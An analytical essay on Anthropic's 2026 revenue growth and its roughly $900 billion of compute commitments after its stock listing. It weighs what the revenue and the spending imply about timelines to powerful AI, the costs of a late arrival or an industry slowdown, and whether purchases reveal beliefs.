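Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's models improved substantially that autumn, although its revenue alone would imply they had hardly improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that publicly available models were getting better quickly at skills useful for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay.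 The researchers aren't spending their own money, so this may overstate how useful the agents are. But none of this use appears in OpenAI's revenue, because the company earns nothing when its own staff use its models.

Shifts in market share probably explain part of the flat autumn. OpenAI gained up to $10 billion of annualized revenue between August and the end of September, during Anthropic's slow summer. OpenAI's revenue then did not grow in October, while Anthropic's rose by $10 billion. This pattern would fit some customers moving back and forth between the two companies.

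OpenAI's two months of flat revenue in the autumn don't refute Amodei's picture of two fast curves, because the lag he describes is much longer than two months. But if revenue can stay flat for a while as models improve, it can also surge for a while because customers have just discovered a product, so the same caution applies to Anthropic's surge in the spring.

If METR is right, Anthropic made the fastest technical progress in its history during one of its slower periods of revenue growth. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly between late July and the end of October than in the spring.

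METR's estimate has weaknesses that revenue figures don't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Quarterly revenue is easier to check, but it is less direct evidence of when powerful AI will arrive.

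### The size of $81 billion

Patel put total human wages at about $50 trillion a year. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion is 0.16% of that. The $50 trillion includes farming, nursing, construction and other work that Claude can't do from a data center. If a third of it, about $17 trillion, pays for work at a computer, Anthropic's revenue is about 0.5% of that smaller total. The one-third share is a guess for illustration.

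Claude may do much more or much less than 0.5% of the world's computer work. If it costs a tenth of what a person would, $81 billion pays for work that would have cost $810 billion, or nearly 5% of the $17 trillion. If customers use it mainly for tasks nobody would have paid a person to do, it may replace very little human work. Even a precise percentage would not show how much AI could do, because 5% of computer work might be half of all programming or a small part of every office job, and only the second would suggest the breadth that powerful AI requires.

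However, the small percentage leaves a lot of room for growth. You and Bye calculate, "very naively" in their words, that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They use this to argue that within six years, either growth will slow down or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. They don't treat the calculation as a forecast.

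### Forecasters who use revenue

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the scenario's numbers and found that revenue was one of the few measures ahead of schedule.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: annualized revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
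| Survey of forecasters: combined revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2025 | About half the actual figure | About twice the forecast |
| *AI 2027*: annualized revenue of the leading company in 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion by the end of October (Anthropic) |
| Epoch AI: Anthropic overtakes OpenAI | By mid-2026 | Apparently by early April |

Epoch AI based its projection on revenue growing 10-fold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI, and warned that growth this fast often slows. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's earlier than projected, though the two companies' different accounting makes the date uncertain.

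People who expected rapid AI progress thus predicted revenue better than the surveyed forecasters did, which counts modestly in their favor. But the same grading found that overall progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was only about 65% as fast as predicted. A regrading in August 2026 raised this to between 70% and 90%. Because revenue exceeded the scenario's prediction despite this slower progress, AI companies apparently need less capability to earn a given amount than the scenario assumed. This makes any particular level of revenue weaker evidence that powerful AI is close.

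In August 2026 the group began using revenue directly in its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) predicts when companies will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is well short of powerful AI. The paper estimates the date in three ways: from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from revenue.

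The revenue method relates sales to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which currently rises about 15 points a year. The project then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder, and calculates when the trend reaches that amount. It expects growth to slow, so it assumes revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year, which means a tenfold increase takes about 18 to 21 points.

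A close fit between revenue and the index is weak evidence that one drives the other, since any two quantities that rise steadily for a few years will appear closely related. The authors acknowledge that their method leaves out the share of compute that serves customers and the profit margin on that compute. They give more weight to the speedup of programmers, partly because it is clearer how large a speedup would correspond to an Automated Coder.

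All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. But the authors chose the inputs themselves, and say they may have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views. Although they used the same revenue data, their median dates after other adjustments were more than two years apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They changed their minds in November, mainly because of METR's report. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup they infer from METR's estimate. The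 methods they list in the November summary extrapolate researchers' judgment, productivity and automation, but not revenue.

One difficulty is that nobody knows how much revenue there would be when powerful AI arrives. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) raised this objection to its own rough calculation, in which industry revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The next table applies the same method to Anthropic, starting from $81 billion at the end of October 2026.

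| Growth a year | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, as in 2023 to 2025 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 6-fold, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| 2.4-fold, the pace since late July | September 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The dates range from late 2027 to 2032, depending on two numbers that nobody can estimate well. Someone who already expects powerful AI in 2028, or in 2032, can find a row and column that support that date.

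### Timelines that fit the growth

All of these dates fall after the forecast window. By the end of April 2027, Anthropic's run rate would be about $256 billion at tenfold growth and about $125 billion at the pace since late July. Neither figure would show whether powerful AI had arrived, because if it arrived in March 2027, its first few weeks of sales would be hard to distinguish from a month of strong Claude Code sales.

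The growth counts against timelines in which AI stalls as a minor product. Suppose that at the end of 2025 an observer gave a 20% chance to powerful AI arriving by the end of 2028, 40% to 2029 through 2035, and 40% to a later date because progress stalls. Suppose also that growth like that of 2026 had a 30% chance in the first case, 25% in the second and 5% in the third. After seeing the growth, the observer should give the three cases 33%, 56% and 11%. The stall has become much less likely, but the early date has gained little on the middle one, going from half as likely to 60% as likely.

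These probabilities are invented, and the last one matters most. A stall could also come after AI has transformed programming and a few other kinds of work. If so, growth like that of 2026 might have had a 20% chance, and the probability of a late date would fall only from 40% to 33%. Anthropic's sales are therefore a strong reason to reconsider for a skeptic who expected businesses to lose interest in AI, but a weak one for a skeptic who expected it to be a huge but limited industry.

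Revenue broken down by kind of work would be a better test than the total. If scientists, lawyers and engineers outside software increased their spending as quickly as programmers did in early 2026, the growth would be harder to attribute to one unusually suitable market. Rapid growth in work whose results are hard to check would be even more informative, because that is where Amodei has the most doubt.

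## When payments fall due and what a late arrival would cost

Anthropic has to pay for most of the compute it has ordered whether or not powerful AI arrives on time. The prospectus gives only a rough payment schedule, but that is enough to estimate how much revenue the company will need and how long it could wait for powerful AI.

### The payment schedule

EconoTimes reports three figures from the November 10 amendment: the $900.9 billion total, $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

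| Period | Due ($ billion) | Share of total | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 8% | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 42% | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 50% | 30 |

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $39 billion a year. Its annual bill will therefore nearly double in the first year of the schedule and then rise to about three times the present level.

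If Anthropic spreads the first year's payments evenly, it will have paid about $41 billion, less than 5% of the total, when the forecast window closes in spring 2027. The heaviest payments come between late 2027 and 2030. That timing would suit a company that expected powerful AI in early 2027, because Amodei thinks the revenue could take another year or two to follow. But it would also suit one that expected powerful AI much later, as long as sales of ordinary Claude kept growing.

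Anthropic's revenue wouldn't have to grow very fast. It would have to rise about 45% above October's run rate of $81 billion to equal the $117 billion annual cost of compute. To earn two dollars for each dollar spent on compute, as Anthropic did in the second quarter, it would have to reach $234 billion, about 2.9 times October's rate.

| Growth a year from October 2026 | Run rate reaches $234 billion |
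|---|---|
| 10-fold | April 2027 |
| 2.4-fold, the pace since late July | January 2028 |
| 2-fold | May 2028 |
| 40% | End of 2029 |

The payment schedule therefore doesn't imply any particular date for powerful AI. Even if revenue grew only 40% a year, far slower than Anthropic has ever grown, it would reach $234 billion before the end of the decade.

A target of two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute may be too strict. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that the ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third because of expensive short-term compute. At 1.72, Anthropic would need about $202 billion in revenue.

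Investors have been counting on more than that. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026 required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic could fall far short of that range and still pay for its compute, though it would disappoint its shareholders. Such projections have a poor record. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Anthropic had told investors its run rate could reach $70 billion by 2028, and the run rate passed that level in September 2026.

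### Cash after the listing

Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, $131.9 billion in all. It then listed on the stock market. Anthropic (2026) puts the company's proceeds from the public offering at about $91.6 billion, and the company raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately. The cash, investments and share sales total just under $250 billion, before underwriters' fees and whatever the company has earned or spent since September.

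*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported the lower figure of $81 billion the day after trading began. That figure excludes the private sale and the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy.

The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Several will get the money back as payment for compute. Their $26 billion would cover more than a third of what Anthropic owes in the first year of the schedule.

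Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit in September. It can draw on a separate credit facility from Amazon only as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors note that this facility expires thirty months after the listing. That would be May 2029, more than a year and a half before the heaviest payments end.

### Three paths for revenue

Compute is not Anthropic's only cost. In the third quarter it took 58% of revenue, and the adjusted operating margin was 15%. The other 27% went to salaries, sales and everything else, apart from stock-based pay and the donation charges. If these other costs stay at about a quarter of revenue, then in billions of dollars

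cash at the end of 2030 = 249.5 + 0.75 × revenue from October 2026 through 2030 − 451.6

The calculation ignores taxes and interest, and assumes that Anthropic neither signs nor cancels any contracts.

| Run rate | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 ($ billion) | Cash at the end of 2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $81 billion | 344 | 56 |
| Doubles to $162 billion by the end of 2028, then stays there | 584 | 236 |
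| Triples each year for two years to $729 billion, then stays there | About 2,180 | About 1,430 |

Anthropic can pay in all three cases. If revenue stays flat, it uses about $10 billion of its cash in the first year and then about $56 billion a year. Without the money from the listing, it would run out of cash in late 2029.

In the flat case, revenue could cover the payments after 2030, but only barely at first. If the remaining $449 billion of payments declined in a straight line to zero by the end of 2045, they would start at about $60 billion a year. Flat revenue would leave $61 billion a year after other costs.

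If revenue doubles by 2029, Anthropic roughly breaks even, and its cash never falls much below $227 billion. If revenue instead triples each year for two years, to $729 billion, Anthropic would need about $365 billion of compute a year, assuming it earns two dollars of revenue per dollar spent on compute. That is three times what it has on order for those years, so it would have to buy the rest late, probably at high prices, or turn customers away as it did in 2026.

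Even if revenue dropped at once to $63 billion, 22% below October's run rate, and stayed there, the cash would last until almost exactly the end of 2030.

These results are too reassuring, because a company with flat sales would probably keep buying compute. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will need more compute than it has ordered. Its total commitments rose by $5.5 billion in the eight days between the first and second amendments alone, and $4.1 billion of that is due before 2031.

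The largest known addition is the extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, at $125 billion to $150 billion. If Anthropic paid for that evenly over the four years, in the flat case it would use about $91 billion a year from 2028 and run out of cash around the middle of 2030.

The averages also understate payments in the most expensive year. If payments rose steadily from $71 billion a year in late 2027, they would have to reach about $164 billion a year by the end of 2030 to add up to the same total. Anthropic would then need $327 billion of revenue, rather than $234 billion, to keep its two-to-one ratio.

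### Contracts Anthropic could drop

Anthropic could save the most by leaving the SpaceX agreements, which it can do by the end of May 2027. They cost about $37 billion a year at the full rate. Leaving them would shrink the yearly gap in the flat case from $56 billion to about $19 billion until 2029, when the agreements would have ended anyway. If the payment schedule includes their full price, the roughly $90 billion saved would have been enough to fund Anthropic through 2030 on flat revenue, even without the listing.

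It could also let short-term compute lapse and cancel whatever Microsoft delivers late, and the conditional Lambda contract may end by itself.

The rest would be much harder to get out of. Sean reports that Anthropic can cancel the Amazon agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums average about $34 billion a year. If the Broadcom leases run for five years, they would add about $32 billion a year once all the equipment had arrived. Together these would cost about $66 billion a year, slightly more than the $61 billion that would be left after other costs if revenue stayed flat.

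Paying Broadcom in debt, up to the $42 billion limit, would cover about nine months of the gap in the flat case, before interest.

### The cost of a late arrival

Suppose Anthropic had counted on powerful AI to raise its revenue to $234 billion by October 2027, and both the technology and the revenue came a year late. If sales stayed at October 2026's level in the meantime, the delay would use up about $56 billion of its cash. A two-year delay would use $113 billion.

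Anthropic can afford either. Its gap after one year would be about a sixteenth of the $900 billion in Amodei's example, because it has ordered much less compute and its products already bring in a lot of money.

A late arrival could also hurt the existing business. Customers who had bought Claude partly to prepare for more capable AI might cut back, and investors might give up on the whole industry. If revenue fell by half in October 2027 and stayed there, Anthropic would lose about $87 billion a year and run out of cash in mid-2030. Leaving its agreement with SpaceX would delay that by about a year.

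The obvious way to cover a gap is to sell more shares, which would be easy at present. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at its listing. At that value, the company could raise $56 billion by issuing new shares equal to about 4% of the company.

But whatever made Anthropic need the money would probably also lower its value. PitchBook estimated that a gross margin below 35% would reduce fair value by 70% to 81%. If Anthropic's value fell that much from $1.5 trillion, it would have to issue new shares equal to 12% to 20% of the company to raise $56 billion, and it might have to do this every year.

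The share price has moved a great deal even without bad news from Anthropic. It closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, when worries about AI sent the main US stock indexes to seven-month lows. It fell to roughly $82 within a week and was above $110 on December 1. Anthropic raised its money when conditions were fairly good, and they may not be good in 2028.

### Customers who can leave

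Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers about 65 times what its customers have committed to pay it. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases, up from $10.8 billion in June. Even if Anthropic received all of that within a year, it would cover only about a fifth of the $70.7 billion due.

Usage fees, which customers can often stop paying at short notice, brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn quotes Anthropic's warning in its filing that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Anthropic also expects its growth rate "to decline over time and to fluctuate from period to period". Growth could slow to 40% a year and still be rapid enough to meet the commitments. Fluctuations are more dangerous than a slowdown because the payments don't adjust to them.

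Losing large customers is one risk. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months and 21% in the third quarter. If all five left and nobody replaced them, October's run rate would fall to about $64 billion, very close to the level at which the cash lasts only until the end of 2030.

Customers are unlikely to leave all at once, but it is not hard for them to leave. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. It cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, so enforcing those rules would cost it about $4 billion to $6 billion a year at October's revenue rate.

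Most customers are too small to matter individually. About 40 million of them supplied 26% of revenue over the past year. They would hurt Anthropic only if something affected them all at once, such as a recession, a clearly better rival model or a price war. Even if Anthropic kept every customer, a 30% price cut with no increase in usage would reduce its run rate to $57 billion.

In the spring, some businesses already had doubts about their AI spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described "sticker shock" in corporate America and cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which AI had not delivered the expected value. OpenAI's Altman called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Anthropic kept growing, although these doubts may have contributed to its slower growth in the summer.

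Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to business customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they can't cancel. This is sensible, but contracted future purchases rose by only $3 billion in a quarter when Anthropic earned $17 billion. Customers have little reason to commit for years while prices are falling and the best model changes every few months.

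The freedom to leave also helps Anthropic, because customers who can stop at any time are more willing to try a new product and to use more of it. Stricter terms would probably make Anthropic's revenue safer but smaller.

### A slowdown by choice

Powerful AI could also arrive late because the industry decided to wait. Amodei has argued for a slowdown that would add a year or two. Its effect on Anthropic's obligations would depend on what the companies agreed to restrict.

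If training more capable models were restricted, Anthropic would still owe the same payments, but it could keep selling its existing Claude models. It could also use some of its research chips to serve customers who now run into usage limits. Once it had met that demand, it would be paying for research hardware it wasn't allowed to use fully.

If the companies limited the building of data centers instead, Anthropic would owe no rent on the undelivered ones, and more of the loss would fall on suppliers and their lenders. A government ban might also excuse Anthropic from some payments, depending on the contracts, but a voluntary agreement probably wouldn't, since Anthropic would have chosen it.

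For a two-year limit on training that began in October 2027, when Anthropic might have about $240 billion, the costs could look like this:

| Kind of slowdown | Average revenue ($ billion a year) | Cash used in two years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry agrees, and sales still double by 2029 | 144 | 18 |
| Industry agrees, and sales stand still | 81 | 113 |
| Anthropic stops alone, and sales fall by half | 40 | 174 |

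The revenue figures are guesses, but revenue would have to be much lower to make an agreed slowdown unaffordable. An agreement would keep competitors from overtaking Claude, and Anthropic could sell each model for longer before having to replace it. A company that stopped alone would lose customers to better models while its payments continued.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, argues that the contracts give Anthropic a reason to resist a pause, because a pause could become a contract dispute with its largest suppliers, some of whom are also among its largest investors. A stock market listing adds pressure from quarterly results, analysts who treat a delayed model as a failure, and shareholders who paid for growth.

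According to the essay, Anthropic's 2023 safety policy implicitly required the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, the month it raised $30 billion.

The contracts don't convincingly explain that change, because Anthropic signed most of them afterwards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the reason was that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The removal is better evidence that competition makes pausing alone unattractive than that Anthropic would oppose an agreement.

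The share price probably gives Anthropic a stronger reason to resist a slowdown than its payments do. If a slowdown delayed all its future profits by two years, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the company would lose about 17% of its value, or $260 billion at the listing price. That is more than twice the $113 billion it would use up if sales stood still. The founders and employees who own shares would lose money personally.

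However, outside shareholders would find it hard to overrule the founders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. The companies that bought shares in the private sale generally have no vote.

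As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This legal duty allows its directors to accept a slowdown but doesn't require them to.

Anthropic's public conduct is some evidence that it would accept a pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that three days after filing confidentially to go public, the company called for keeping open the option to slow or pause AI development. It had also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, which cost it a $200 million contract and, it told a court, put billions in revenue at risk. That was a real sacrifice for a principle, though a small one compared with giving up two years of growth.

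Anthropic's support for a slowdown has always been conditional. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the June proposal depended on agreement among global peers and a way to enforce it. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI. He reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company can safely endorse an agreement it doesn't expect anyone to sign, so Anthropic's statements of support are weak evidence of what it would do if it were offered one.

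An agreement might even help Anthropic against its competitors. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times as large as Anthropic's, although differences in accounting make the comparison rough. It also reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on language model APIs, nearly twice OpenAI's share. A company that leads the market and is close to breaking even can wait more easily than one that needs new investors every year. Competitors may therefore suspect Anthropic's motives.

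The question may soon become urgent. Rijo reports that Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it may "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI. Slowing down would also be cheaper now than later. At the time of an agreement in early 2027, Anthropic would owe about $71 billion a year. From October 2027 it will owe about $117 billion a year, and more if it keeps signing contracts, so its financial reasons to resist a slowdown will grow each year without one.

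## Whether spending on this scale implies confidence in the forecast

From late 2027 Anthropic will owe its suppliers more than $100 billion a year. It is tempting to conclude that nobody would sign for that much without believing the forecast. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The purchases are very costly.
2. They pay off only if powerful AI arrives close to the forecast date.
3. The buyer bears the loss if it doesn't.
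4. The buyer therefore believes the forecast.

Each of the three premises is only partly true, and all three were closer to the truth in 2025 than they are now. If they were fully true, the conclusion would more or less follow, since few people take a ruinous bet that they expect to lose.

### The cost of being wrong

Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute that the headline total leaves out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Adding this to the later figure of $900.9 billion gives between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

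However, the argument depends on how much Anthropic would lose if it were wrong about powerful AI, and that is far less than the total. If sales stayed flat while the company waited an extra year, it would use up about $56 billion, less than 4% of its $1.5 trillion value at listing. Leaders with no view about powerful AI might accept that risk just to keep up with ordinary demand.

Anthropic has also lost little of its investors' money so far, though most of the cost is still to come. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October, so it had used up about $10 billion, net, since its founding.

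Anthropic's purchases in 2025 were much riskier, given its size at the time. It spent more than ten times its revenue on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and 1.6 times its revenue in 2025, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). That puts its 2025 spending on them at about $7.3 billion, on revenue of $4.6 billion. By the end of that year it had also signed contracts for about $105 billion of future capacity, or 23 times its 2025 revenue, so its leaders must have expected enormous growth.

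### Ways to profit without powerful AI

Revenue can grow enormously without powerful AI. By the first half of 2026, compute took only 48% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Huxiu, and customers were paying for models that nobody claims meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Anthropic's revenue would need to grow only about 40% a year for the rest of the decade to support its present contracts comfortably.

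Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research, which earns nothing until it leads to a better model. A company that expected AI to stop improving would cut this research and keep the money, so the spending is good evidence that Anthropic expects further progress. It is poor evidence of how soon Anthropic expects that progress, because a company that expected fifteen years of steady improvement would also have to match its competitors' models every year or lose its customers.

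The defender could also argue, probably rightly, that 40% growth for several years isn't ordinary, and that customers will spend three times as much only if Claude becomes much better. But a much better model could still fall well short of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

### Who would bear the loss

Suppliers and their lenders financed most of the hardware, so they would share the losses if Anthropic failed. Since November, public shareholders have also been exposed to those losses. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reports that investors paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and that Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. These buyers now own a little over 5% of the company. Some professional investors stayed away. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager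 Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was too high given how much was unknown about the size of the market and Anthropic's defenses against competitors.

The founders, who decide on the purchases, hold most of their voting power through a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote but, according to Anthropic's prospectus, no economic rights. A bad purchase can't reduce the value of that share, though the founders would lose a great deal on their ordinary shares. But Amodei wrote in January 2026 that they had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes a financial loss matter less to them personally.

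Anthropic's founders would lose more than money if the company went bankrupt. They say they are building frontier AI because they want a company concerned with safety to be among the leaders, and a bankrupt company can't be. This is the best reason to think they take the risk of bankruptcy seriously. It also gives them a reason to buy compute that has little to do with their timeline, because Anthropic needs a lot of compute to be among the leaders whether powerful AI is two years away or ten.

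Sales by existing shareholders are another possible sign of confidence, but a weak one. In the version of the offering filed on November 17, the day before pricing, Anthropic listed existing holders as selling 23.6 million of the 825 million shares, or less than 3%. Holders who thought the company's prospects were exaggerated would have wanted to sell more, but underwriters usually discourage large insider sales at a listing.

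### Probability and payoff

Even if all three premises were true, a purchase would not reveal how likely the buyer thought powerful AI was. A purchase that costs *C* and brings a gain of *G* with probability *p* is worth making, on average, if

*p* × *G* > *C*

A 10% chance of gaining $1 trillion and a 50% chance of gaining $200 billion are both worth $100 billion on average, so either would justify spending that much. An observer who sees the buyer spend $100 billion can infer only that the buyer's estimated probability of success is at least the cost divided by the potential gain, and only the buyer can estimate that gain.

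| Gain if powerful AI arrives on time | Lowest probability that justifies spending $100 billion |
|---|---|
| $200 billion | 50% |
| $500 billion | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 10% |
| $5 trillion | 2% |

Amodei expects powerful AI to bring the industry trillions of dollars a year. If he also expects Anthropic to get a large share of that, the last two rows may be closest to his view. The more valuable he thinks powerful AI would be, the less can be inferred from Anthropic's purchases about how likely he thinks it is.

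Decision theorists have worked on this problem for a century. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure people's beliefs by the bets they would accept, but he saw that he would first have to measure how much they wanted the prizes. His solution was to start with an event that a person considers as likely as not and doesn't care about for its own sake. Bets on that event show how the person values different prizes, and bets on other events can then show the person's beliefs.

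The statistician Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that a person whose choices are consistent enough acts as if guided by one set of probabilities and one scale of values. Treating those probabilities as the person's beliefs requires assuming that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever else happens.

In a 1971 letter to Leonard Savage, the economist Robert Aumann challenged the assumption that a person's bets reveal his beliefs. He imagined a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks the two equally likely, because money would mean nothing to him if she died. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from the bet would overestimate his confidence that she will survive.

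Powerful AI could change the value of money. If it made nearly everyone rich, extra profit would matter little afterwards, so someone who expected this would have less reason to buy compute for profit. But if whoever ran the leading systems gained lasting influence over the world, leading could matter more than any sum of money. Someone who wanted that influence might then buy a great deal of compute for an outcome they thought unlikely.

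One solution is to ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed in 1983 how such hypothetical choices can help separate beliefs from values. A simpler solution is to ask people what they believe. Charles Manski argued for this in *Measuring Expectations* (2004), because the same choices can fit many combinations of expectations and preferences. Amodei has already said he gives the forecast roughly even odds, so his purchases can only be used to check whether he acts consistently with that estimate. They fit 50%, but they would also fit 15% or 80%.

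### Reading timelines from interest rates

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish tried a similar inference on the whole economy, using interest rates adjusted for inflation, or real rates. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to kill them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money. Long-term real rates were low when the three published their argument in early 2023, so they concluded that financial markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

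The standard formula behind the part about wealth is

real interest rate = impatience + *θ* × expected growth

Here *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1% a year, and the economy will grow 2% a year without transformative AI or 10% a year with it. If *θ* is 1 and people see a 50% chance of transformative AI, the ten-year interest rate comes to about 6.2%. If *θ* is 2, a 14% chance produces the same rate. An economist who doesn't know *θ* can't tell from the rate whether people put the chance at 50% or 14%.

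A rate of 6.2% is easier to interpret if we know how far it has risen. With no chance of transformative AI, the rate would be 3% in the first case and 5% in the second, so reaching 6.2% would take a rise of 3.2 points in the first and 1.2 in the second. For Anthropic, the comparable measure is the change in the ratio of its commitments to its sales, and that ratio hardly moved in 2026. If the company had become much more confident in the forecast that year, it would probably have let the ratio rise, unless its suppliers couldn't deliver more.

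Interest rates have some advantages over one company's contracts because they combine the judgments of a huge number of people with money at stake, few of whom have an AI company to promote. But rates can also rise because technology companies borrow heavily to build data centers, whatever anyone believes about powerful AI. And rates can stay low because investors have never thought seriously about powerful AI, rather than because they think it unlikely.

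### What rivals spend

Comparing Anthropic with its competitors gives a rough test of whether belief in a near date explains the spending. If it does, companies whose leaders expect powerful AI later, or give no date, should spend less. The table shows the capital spending that the big technology companies reported for 2025 and planned early in 2026. For Anthropic, which rents most of its hardware, it shows spending on compute and infrastructure.

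| Company | 2025 | 2026 | Leader's stated timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | About $200 billion | No date |
| Microsoft | About $118 billion | No calendar-year plan | No date |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | Up to $185 billion | About 50% by 2030 |
| Meta | $72 billion | Up to $135 billion | A few years to seven or more |
| Anthropic | About $7 billion | $9.9 billion in the third quarter | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

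Amazon plans to spend the most, though some of that is for warehouses. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified the plan by customer demand, saying in February 2026 that Amazon was earning money from new AI capacity as fast as it could install it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told Patel in 2025 that it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to announce that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work). He proposed 10% growth in the world economy as a better test.

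Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, shared a stage with Amodei at Davos in January 2026 and put the chance of AI with all of a human's cognitive abilities at about 50% by the end of the decade. Google has since sought even more money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

Some of this spending depends on Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent capacity to it. Its minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, about 5% of Amazon's planned spending for 2026, and its payments to Google are about 9% of Alphabet's. The cloud companies buy equipment before they collect rent on it, so Anthropic's share of one year's building could be several times larger than these percentages. Even so, most of the building is for other customers and the companies' own products.

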